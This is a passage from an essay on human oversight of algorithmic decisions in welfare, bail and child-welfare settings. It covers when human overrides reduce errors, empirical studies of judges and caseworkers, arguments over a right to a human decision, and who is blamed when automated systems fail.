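The error rate without her would be e, so she reduces it only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. If there are only two possible answers, such as confirm and reject, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

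The caseworker gets about 2,000 flags a month. Suppose 5 percent of them, or 100, are wrong, and she catches 40 of those. If she also rejects 1 percent of the 1,900 correct flags, she adds 19 errors, and the office ends the month with 79 errors instead of 100. If she rejects 3 percent, she adds 57, and the office ends with 117. Her overrides reduce the total only if she rejects fewer than about 2.1 percent of the correct flags.

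If the provider improves the system until only 1 percent of its flags are wrong, and she still catches 40 percent of those, she corrects only eight mistakes in the month. She then breaks even if she rejects about 0.4 percent of the correct flags. A caseworker who rejects 1 percent of them would now do more harm than good, although she was useful before the improvement and her judgement has not changed.

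This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but a missed rent payment may hurt the cleaner far more than one month's payment to a cheat hurts the office. If wrongly stopping a payment does ten times as much harm as wrongly making one, the caseworker can reject ten times as many correct flags before her overrides do more harm than good: about 21 percent of them with the older system and 4 percent with the better one. A minister who thinks that paying a cheat is twice as bad as stopping an honest claimant's money would halve the original limits. The minister and someone who accepts the tenfold weighting could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to keep the caseworker.

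Few studies report both how often people override an AI's errors and how often they overturn its correct answers, but the knee-scan experiment by Wang and colleagues gives enough detail for a rough estimate. The clinicians overrode about two-thirds of the AI's errors and, judging from their remaining mistakes, overturned less than 1 percent of its correct diagnoses. They could have overturned more than 6 percent of the correct diagnoses before doing worse than the AI alone.

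### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the caseworker does.

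They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gap, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The first comparison helps an office that must employ a caseworker anyway decide whether the software is worth having. If the office is deciding whether to keep the caseworker, it needs to know how the software performs without her.

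The average also combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of each from one set of experiments, in which the interface was the same and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. That was below the AI's own 73 percent, so they changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

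They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the evidence that specialists resist bad advice better than novices do. It also means that the people who most need the AI's help may be the least able to oversee it.

The type of task also mattered. People and AI together lost accuracy, on average, when choosing between fixed options, and confirming or rejecting a flag is a choice of this kind. They seemed to do better when producing something open-ended, such as a text, but that gain could be due to chance.

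Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. They also excluded simple predictive models, so their results apply more to an office that consults a chatbot than to one that uses a fraud score.

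Experiments like these are limited as evidence about oversight because researchers chose the tasks, many participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and the results varied widely between experiments. Evidence from courts and public agencies covers real decisions but is harder to interpret.

### Judges who depart from bail scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who handled 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations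 to detain.

The law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Their success is therefore unusually easy to define, but still difficult to measure. A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a new crime outside, so nobody finds out whether the judge needed to detain him. To compare a judge with the algorithm, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the judge had released the defendants he jailed but the algorithm would have freed.

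The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a certain level. Those judges' cases show roughly how often that whole group would misbehave if released. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100 percent, and repeated this for a range of scores.

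They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the 80 percent with the lowest scores had been released instead. Without this step, a lenient judge would seem worse at assessing risk just because she released more people.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though the margin of error on that figure is wide.

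Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 percent later missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. If that is right, the defendants they jailed were on average less risky than those they released.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, so the study does not show that overrides always fail. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator could not have used override rates to tell the two groups apart.

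### What the overseer knows that the system does not

The two groups of judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. For instance, a pretrial officer's report might mention signs of mental illness, which did not count towards the score. In a survey, the better judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when they set bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

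Extra information can also mislead judges. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

Even the better judges had little information to base their decisions on. Judges in this city generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

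Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. They know a good deal about their cases because they hear the caller's account and can look up the family's records. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. For the families with the highest estimated risk that a child would be removed from home, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

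The tool had a fault that sometimes made it read a zero where a family had a history, so staff saw scores that were too low or, occasionally, too high. Creating such errors for an experiment would have been unethical, but because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could recalculate the scores and check what staff had done when the score they saw was wrong.

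Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the families who would have qualified for the mandatory label before its introduction, and 71 percent afterwards. But they did not follow the tool blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores then received services, compared with 15 percent of the rest, which suggests that staff had identified real problems.

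They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Because they were studying past events, they could not test either explanation. If the second is right, people hired since 2016 may catch fewer faults, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

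Caseworkers in the benefits office are in a similar position to the hotline staff if they can open the payslip, but are closer to the bail judges if they have only a printed summary and a few minutes. This difference in information and time probably explains part of the conflict between the two studies.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Part of the conflict also comes from the choice of benchmark. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that staff were more likely to reject a mandatory label when it was wrong. That is encouraging, but the same figures look bad if one treats the recalculated score as the right answer.

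Staff declined to investigate 34 percent of all families with a mandatory label, and 43 percent of those labeled by mistake. Most of these overrides could be right only if at least about 40 percent of the labels were wrong. According to the study, the displayed scores were usually equal or very close to the correct ones, so the share of wrong labels was probably much lower. If so, the staff's overrides of the mandatory label added more mistakes than they removed.

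That verdict would be unfair, because staff can have good reasons not to investigate a call with a high score. A colleague may have visited the family last week, or the caller may have described something trivial. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the homes that staff decided not to visit, so researchers cannot fully check the staff's decisions. The bail judges look worse partly because the law gave them a single aim that researchers could measure.

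Even there, the measure is imperfect, because a new arrest is not the same as a new crime, and police may arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct. An algorithm trained to predict arrests will do well on a test that counts arrests, even where arrests are a poor guide to crime.

The algorithm may also be unfair, even judged only by the risk it is meant to predict. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a sophisticated model for New York City would recommend release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, even though the model had no data on race or ethnicity. A judge who followed every recommendation would have a perfect compliance record and would reproduce that disparity.

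Overrides can create disparities of their own. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk predictions. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money for release from defendants with low or moderate risk. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased the share of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, although the predictions had not changed. Albright attributes the increase to judges being able to share the blame if they follow a lenient recommendation and the defendant reoffends.

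That cover did not seem to benefit everyone equally. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. According to Albright's slides, this happened because judges departed from these recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. The abstract of the 2025 version does not mention the wider gap, so that finding is best treated as tentative. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who cite a 2019 version, mention as another cause that judges in whiter counties complied with the tool more. A statewide gap could therefore grow even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

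Other places did not show the same effect. In Allegheny County, the tool did not significantly change racial differences. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

These studies leave open whether overseers would resist a system that plainly discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The team reported at a conference that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI it came from.

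If an overseer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, d equals f, and by the formula she reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. In the experiment, the professionals were no more likely to override the discriminatory system than the fair one. This does not show that they overrode right and wrong outputs equally often, because the experiment compared two systems rather than individual pieces of advice.

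The participants' oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced bias against one gender but not against one nationality. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems reasonable, at least for reviewers who see one applicant at a time and have no guidance on when to override.

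### The case for taking the person out

If a system does better alone, requiring human review means accepting more mistakes. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the city they studied, with no more people in jail. Releasing everybody instead would free about 1,950 more people a year. Total misconduct would rise, but the rate among released defendants would be slightly lower than now. Anyone who defends the judges' discretion on grounds of accuracy has to explain why the people judges now detain, and not others, should stay in jail.

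Walter (2023) applied this reasoning to the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it. He argued that lawmakers had overlooked how often human monitors fail, and that people should monitor an AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that kind of case. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since most oversight rules presume that a person helps unless someone shows otherwise.

A general rule against oversight would be as careless as a general rule for it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points to operators who successfully took over when their autonomous car got into danger. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green is as pessimistic as Walter about reviewers but also rejects simply leaving governments to rely on autonomous algorithms.

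Full automation would also lose the better decisions of the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm. The city could let only those judges override the algorithm, if it could identify them. Years of experience, sex, race and political party did not predict which judges beat it, though former police officers were less likely to do so. Past results are more useful. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted that she would do one percentage point worse than the algorithm, she did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to justify taking away a judge's discretion.

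Defenders of oversight also reply that average accuracy hides rare and severe failures. A tired caseworker makes scattered mistakes, but a software fault can affect thousands of people in the same week. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw this lesson from Allegheny County, where the tool treated some families' histories as zeros. If it had decided alone, nobody would have investigated those families.

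Suppose the benefits office's better system, with its error rate of 1 percent, works normally for eleven months of the year, but in the twelfth a faulty link to the tax records makes 30 percent of its flags wrong. Without review, the system makes 20 mistakes in each normal month and 600 in the bad one, or 820 in the year. Now add a caseworker who catches 40 percent of wrong flags and rejects 1 percent of correct ones. Her review raises the number of mistakes in each normal month to about 32, but lowers it to about 374 in the bad month and about 724 for the year. Anyone who measured her performance in a normal month would have recommended removing her.

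Much depends on whether she would catch 40 percent of the errors in the bad month. The hotline staff's performance suggests that she might if she can see correct records, but she might instead do what the physicians did and keep changing right answers to match a failing AI. There may also be a safeguard that takes less work. A program that raised an alarm whenever an unusual number of records came back as zero could have caught Allegheny's fault without anybody reviewing every case, but only if someone had thought of that fault beforehand.

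Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were accepting many minor offences to prevent a few grave ones. The result was similar when they counted only arrests for violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. This is good evidence against the idea that the judges' mistakes were mostly harmless. However, the weights used the lowest available cost in each category, for example treating offences against people as assaults rather than murders, so the check gives little weight to the worst outcomes. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 cases, a study of 37,855 cases would most likely contain no example of it.

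## Whether people are owed a human decision

If the benefits office's software makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers would, anyone who wants caseworkers only to catch errors should let the software decide. Some lawyers and philosophers think the cleaner is entitled to a human decision anyway, for reasons that have little to do with error rates, and they would accept some extra mistakes to give him one.

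Article 22 of the GDPR gives some legal force in Europe to the idea that people are owed a human decision, and American courts have moved slightly in the same direction. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held on due process grounds that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has clearly justified or precisely defined such a right.

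### Deciding each case on its own facts

Binns (2020), in *Human Judgement in Algorithmic Loops*, defends human involvement on the grounds of individual justice, the ideal that officials should decide each case on its merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. A statistical system scores the cleaner using data on past claimants who resemble him in the details the office records. However many details the office records, some case will depend on one it left out, such as an employer paying March's wages late. In Binns's view, it takes human judgement to notice that such a detail matters and to decide how much.

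One reply is that people generalise too, and that the office could add a field for late wages. A defender of individual justice can accept both points. The new field would help the next person whose employer pays late, but not the next person with a problem nobody foresaw. A caseworker who works by rule of thumb can still change her mind when the cleaner explains. But this argument supports a human decision only when the caseworker has time to listen to him, not when she confirms ninety flags without reading them.

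*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule by how far it accounts for individual circumstances, how uncertain it is and how much harm it can do. By that test, software that recommends films can safely ignore unusual people, but software that stops rent money should consider more information about each claimant, and perhaps make no decision when the result is uncertain. The cleaner might do better under such a system than under a hurried caseworker, so individual justice does not always require a human decision.

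Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns across a population, whereas courts have earned theirs by examining the individual closely. Huq replies that the state often acts on population statistics, as when it requires everyone to wear a seat belt. He sees no obvious objection to using them to predict, for example, whether a defendant will miss court.

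He is more cautious about deciding what somebody has already done, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend in the room believes it because she can see it. If the screen were another colour, the friend would probably notice, but the owner would still believe it was blue. Punishing people on evidence like the owner's does not deter them, because the evidence would be the same if they had behaved well.

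A fraud flag is an accusation about past conduct. If the cleaner scores 87 partly because many people in his trade hide income, he has a good complaint, because being honest could not have lowered that part of his score. But his complaint is about the evidence, and software that read his payslips correctly would resolve it without a caseworker. Huq adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so a loss of deterrence does not give the cleaner a right to anything.

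Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated systems rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A child-welfare worker who once asked whether a family needed help may instead ask how likely a court is to remove the child. Accuracy figures cannot resolve this objection, because they measure how well the system answers the new question. However, Solove and Matsumi accept that people often review algorithmic output badly, so having a caseworker review the score would not necessarily restore the original question.

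### Being judged by someone who could stand in one's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to become so good that the need to catch their errors will be a weaker reason for keeping human judgment. They therefore base their case on democratic equality, which would apply even if machines were perfect. They argue that equal citizens govern themselves, so those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror decides knowing that she could be a defendant herself, a risk that a machine does not face, however accurate it is. They conclude that courts will not be ready for robot jurors until robots can also be defendants.

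Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that this shared exposure makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A court's software could be programmed to reduce every tenth sentence, but on their view that would not be mercy.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be subject to the kind of judgment they pass, but argues that this serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the point is to stop judges from being callous towards people unlike themselves, an impartial AI judge might not need to be subject to such judgment. This reply fails if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson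 believe, and no experiment could settle whether it is.

Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. This is true of any single act of mercy, but a person can have a right to ask for mercy without a right to receive it, as a prisoner who applies for a pardon does. The stronger objection is that role reversal suits some settings much better than others. Jurors come from the public and return to it, but a caseworker with a secure salary may never claim benefits, and a Cigna doctor signing fifty denials in ten seconds is unlikely to imagine herself as any of the patients.

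### How review on request works

American constitutional law generally requires the state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something away from them. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that automated systems undermine both. If the software keeps no usable record of the rule it applied, the agency cannot tell people why they lost their money, and they cannot prepare an answer. Programmers can also change a rule by accident when they turn it into code. If the official at the hearing then defers to the computer, the hearing gives people little protection. Citron's remedies include a record of how the system reached each decision, and hearing officers who explain why they relied on it. Software could still make the initial decision, as long as the person affected could effectively challenge it.

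For the cleaner, a review would begin with a letter saying that software had stopped his payment and that he could object. The letter would give a reason he could answer, such as "two wage payments in April, one treated as undeclared income". He would send in his March payslip, and a reviewer with the power to restore the payment would look at it and reply by a fixed date. She would also need guidance. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites an EU Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data, which required member states to give clear and precise rules to the officials who review automated matches.

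*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people affected by AI decisions should have a right to contest them, and shows that lawmakers can design this right in different ways. A law can set exact rules or broad standards, and it can regulate only the procedure or also set the grounds on which a person wins. Under a purely procedural law, the cleaner would get an answer within, say, ten days. Under a law that also set the grounds, he would know that showing the two wages belonged to different months was enough to win. The second kind of law gives him much more, because an office can follow the required procedure and still refuse him.

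Even a good review procedure fails some people at each stage. Suppose the software wrongly stops the payments of 100 honest claimants in a month. Sixty understand from the letter that they may object, but only 30 do, because the other 30 cannot take time off work, cannot pay for advice or do not want trouble with the office. The reviewer restores 24 payments. If half of these arrive after the rent is due, the review has fully protected only 12 of the 100.

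Clearer letters and free advice would raise the first two numbers. The remedy for the delay is to keep paying until the review is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits stop. This means the office also goes on paying people who are cheating, and it may never recover the money. But if payments stop during the review, the cleaner could be evicted, and winning his appeal later would not get his home back.

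### The case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq takes the argument from hearings most seriously. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq answers that policymakers should consider everyone a review process affects, and that giving people like Taylor a human reviewer could produce more errors in total.

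His reason is that undeserving people appeal too. Suppose the benefits office's software also rightly stops 1,900 payments in the same month, 200 of those claimants object, and the reviewer believes 30 of them. She has then corrected 24 mistakes and made 30 new ones, so the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 106. Who objects also matters. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low but correct grades, and flawed reviewers raise them.

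If wrongly stopping a payment is ten times as bad as wrongly making one, though, this reviewer has done far more good than harm. In bail cases, wrongly releasing someone might be worse than wrongly detaining them, since Huq points out that wrongly reversing a decision to detain can lead to a violent crime. His argument therefore defeats the case for a universal right to human review, but not for a right limited to decisions where wrongful refusals do the most damage.

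Huq also cites a natural experiment with a very simple algorithm, the federal sentencing guidelines. Until 2005, they largely fixed the range within which American judges could sentence. After the Supreme Court made them advisory, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is a good reason to be wary of discretion, although, as Huq accepts, a difference between two sentences does not show that either was wrong.

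He also doubts that human decisions are kinder. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings in a hurry, and that stranger may dislike her. Some people find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they do not feel judged.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, an agency must not train its tool on flawed data, and the tool must meet common industry standards of performance. The tool must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq says more work is needed to establish what this requires. He would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgement or in cases where there is nothing suitable to predict. For example, an employer with no good measure of job performance should not let software rate its staff.

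With this right, a court that discovered the double-wage error could order the agency to correct it for everyone, including the many claimants who never complained. That is a large advantage over individual review. But the order might come a year after the cleaner missed his rent, and the court might never have heard of the error if nobody had objected to a flag. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help reveal faults in a system. An agency could use each successful objection to search for other people with the same problem, which would get the cleaner his money and improve the software.

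The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, and Huq's objections to human decisions don't apply to it, because he thinks machines are unsuited to most of what trials decide. He is writing about large numbers of similar decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail. His case there assumes that agencies will test and repair their tools, which Australia's Robodebt scheme gives reason to doubt. The other side has to assume that the official who decides will really consider the person, and that is equally doubtful in an office with ninety flags a day. Someone who values judgment by an equal for its own sake would not be persuaded by better error rates, and would not persuade someone who thinks the cleaner mainly wants his rent by appealing to equality.

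### Whether people find human decisions fairer

In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2021) asked a large sample of Americans to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings. The experiments varied whether the judge was a person or an AI, the type of case (bail, sentencing or consumer arbitration), whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer.

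A hearing raised the ratings of both human and AI judges, so people saw some value in speaking to a machine. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could be rated almost as highly as a human judge who did neither. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the judge would understand the defendant seemed to matter less. If so, much of the preference could disappear once people believed that AI judges made fewer mistakes. But these participants had nothing at stake, and people who have lost money or liberty may care more about who listened to them.

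A preference for human decisions can also lead to worse ones. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018. The city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the opposite worry, that a person's presence may reassure people without improving anything. It describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI. The first relies on the AI alone, while in the second, doctors review its treatment plans. Research suggests people are more comfortable with the second, perhaps because they assume a doctor can explain the plan, change it or answer for it. If the doctor can do none of these things, patients trust the second hospital more for no good reason. A benefits office could exploit the same effect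 by putting a caseworker's signature on letters she never reads, and the cleaner might then be less likely to object.

People may still have good reasons for wanting a person involved in a decision. Corrêa and colleagues find three claims in the literature about how human oversight could make AI fairer: it could reduce bias, make someone responsible, and bring in empathy. The claim about bias is the weakest as a general rule. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, and Corrêa and colleagues stress that overseers need to know the context in which a system is used to prevent discrimination.

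The claim about responsibility is stronger, because a person can owe the cleaner an explanation or compensation and software cannot. But this does not mean that the person responsible should be the caseworker. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the AI Act may place too much of the burden on appointed overseers, whom they call the weakest link.

A person can still offer empathy, but often has no chance to. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns, by talking to a failing student, that he is looking after his siblings, and gives him more time. They criticise the AI Act for not requiring that overseers have enough time for their work. A caseworker with five minutes for each flag will rarely ring the cleaner to ask why he was paid twice.

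## Who answers when oversight fails

Suppose the caseworker confirms the system's flag on the cleaner, he misses his rent, and his landlord evicts him. He could blame the caseworker, her manager, the agency head who chose the system, or the company that built it. Some philosophers argue that in cases like this nobody may deserve the blame. Research on accidents suggests that people will blame someone anyway, usually the person most directly involved in operating the system.

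### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary product explains in the operating manual what the device will do, and so passes control to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

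A machine that learns does not fit this division because it changes its own rules after the sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because by then the lift's behaviour depended on what it had learned in that building. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make some errors, so the mistake does not necessarily mean the lift was badly made. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

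In a footnote about software that detects lung cancer, he rejects the idea of having a human expert check every diagnosis, because the software was meant for places without an expert. If every machine could have one, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." That goes too far, since a pathologist with good software may get through more samples than one without. But he did anticipate the problem at Cigna, where proper reviews would have used up the labour that the software saved.

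The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers can say they warned of the risk and did not choose the target. The commander who sent the weapon could not predict its target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody would be responsible and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

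The benefits office could have this kind of gap if its fraud system retrained itself each month on the caseworkers' confirmations. Hurried staff confirm flags on people with two wages in one month, the system treats each confirmation as proven fraud, and after a year it gives all such claimants high scores. No programmer wrote that rule, and the caseworker sees only the score. But the provider chose to let the system learn from confirmations and could have guessed that tired people confirm too much, so it could have foreseen this type of failure even though it could not foresee the cleaner's flag. Matthias allows for this reply when he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

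### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a human operator a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, then had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still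 had the old ones.

French investigators included training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes. American news reports focused first on the pilots. Under the certification rules, blame also tended to fall on the pilots, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and any failure after that can only be the pilot's.

Elish does not claim that operators are blameless or that they always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the computerised radiation machine Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and both the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story came out, months of inquiries had traced the fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely immediately after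 a well-publicised accident, when the operator seems to have been in a position to prevent it. The benefits office will seldom make the news, but the cleaner's lawyer will probably find the caseworker first because her name is on the confirmation.

### How both can be true

Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same system, because Matthias asks whom people can fairly blame and Elish asks whom they do blame. If nobody's decision explains why the cleaner was flagged, the agency still has to tell him something, and the only name in his file is the caseworker's. Elish writes that operators "absorb" responsibility when such gaps arise.

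An operator can also take the blame when there is no responsibility gap. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for a critical water level, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks. Many people were at fault, yet the headlines blamed "human error". In such cases, investigators need to look further up the organisation. If nobody is to blame, the victim still needs a way to get compensation.

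*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who consider the gap unfixable fatalists, and those who think existing institutions can cope with it deflationists. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a simple reason to think the gap is small: Sparrow's commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, so he had control and can be blamed. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one target in fifty is responsible for exposing people to that danger, but the argument is weaker for a particular death that nobody could foresee. In the benefits office, the argument usefully shifts attention from the caseworker to the head of the agency, who decided to switch the system on.

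People also mean different things by responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the cleaner's case, there is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame, and a moral accountability gap if nobody can explain to him why he lost his money. There is a public accountability gap if officials cannot explain the system to citizens, and an active responsibility gap if the people who build and run it do not see preventing harm as their job. Disciplining the caseworker might appear to settle who is to blame, but it would not address the other three gaps.

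### How much the person's answer can change

The caseworker's options depended on how the office connected her to the software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements using "oracle machines", a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a program can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

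In "trivial monitoring", the program makes no real queries to the person overseeing it. The person can stop the program but cannot otherwise affect what it produces, like a driver whose route planner offers only one route to accept or reject. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, so its output is fixed for every input, regardless of who monitors it.

In an endpoint action, the program makes one real query at the end, and the answer becomes the result. For example, a route planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the oracle's answer unchanged.

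An involved interaction has more than one real query, and there may be no limit set in advance. The planner's first question is when the driver has to arrive, and its next is what she is carrying. Each question depends on her earlier answers, and the planner may end up suggesting the train. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can consult the oracle repeatedly and keep working with the answers.

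The caseworker is hard to classify under this scheme. Her choice between "confirm" and "reject" resembles the driver's single route, which would make her a trivial monitor even though her click decides whether the cleaner gets his money. But if "pay" and "suspend" count as two possible results, she performs an endpoint action. The scheme measures influence on a computation, which can differ from influence on somebody's life. Chiodo and colleagues accept that being able to stop a machine is a crucial safety role.

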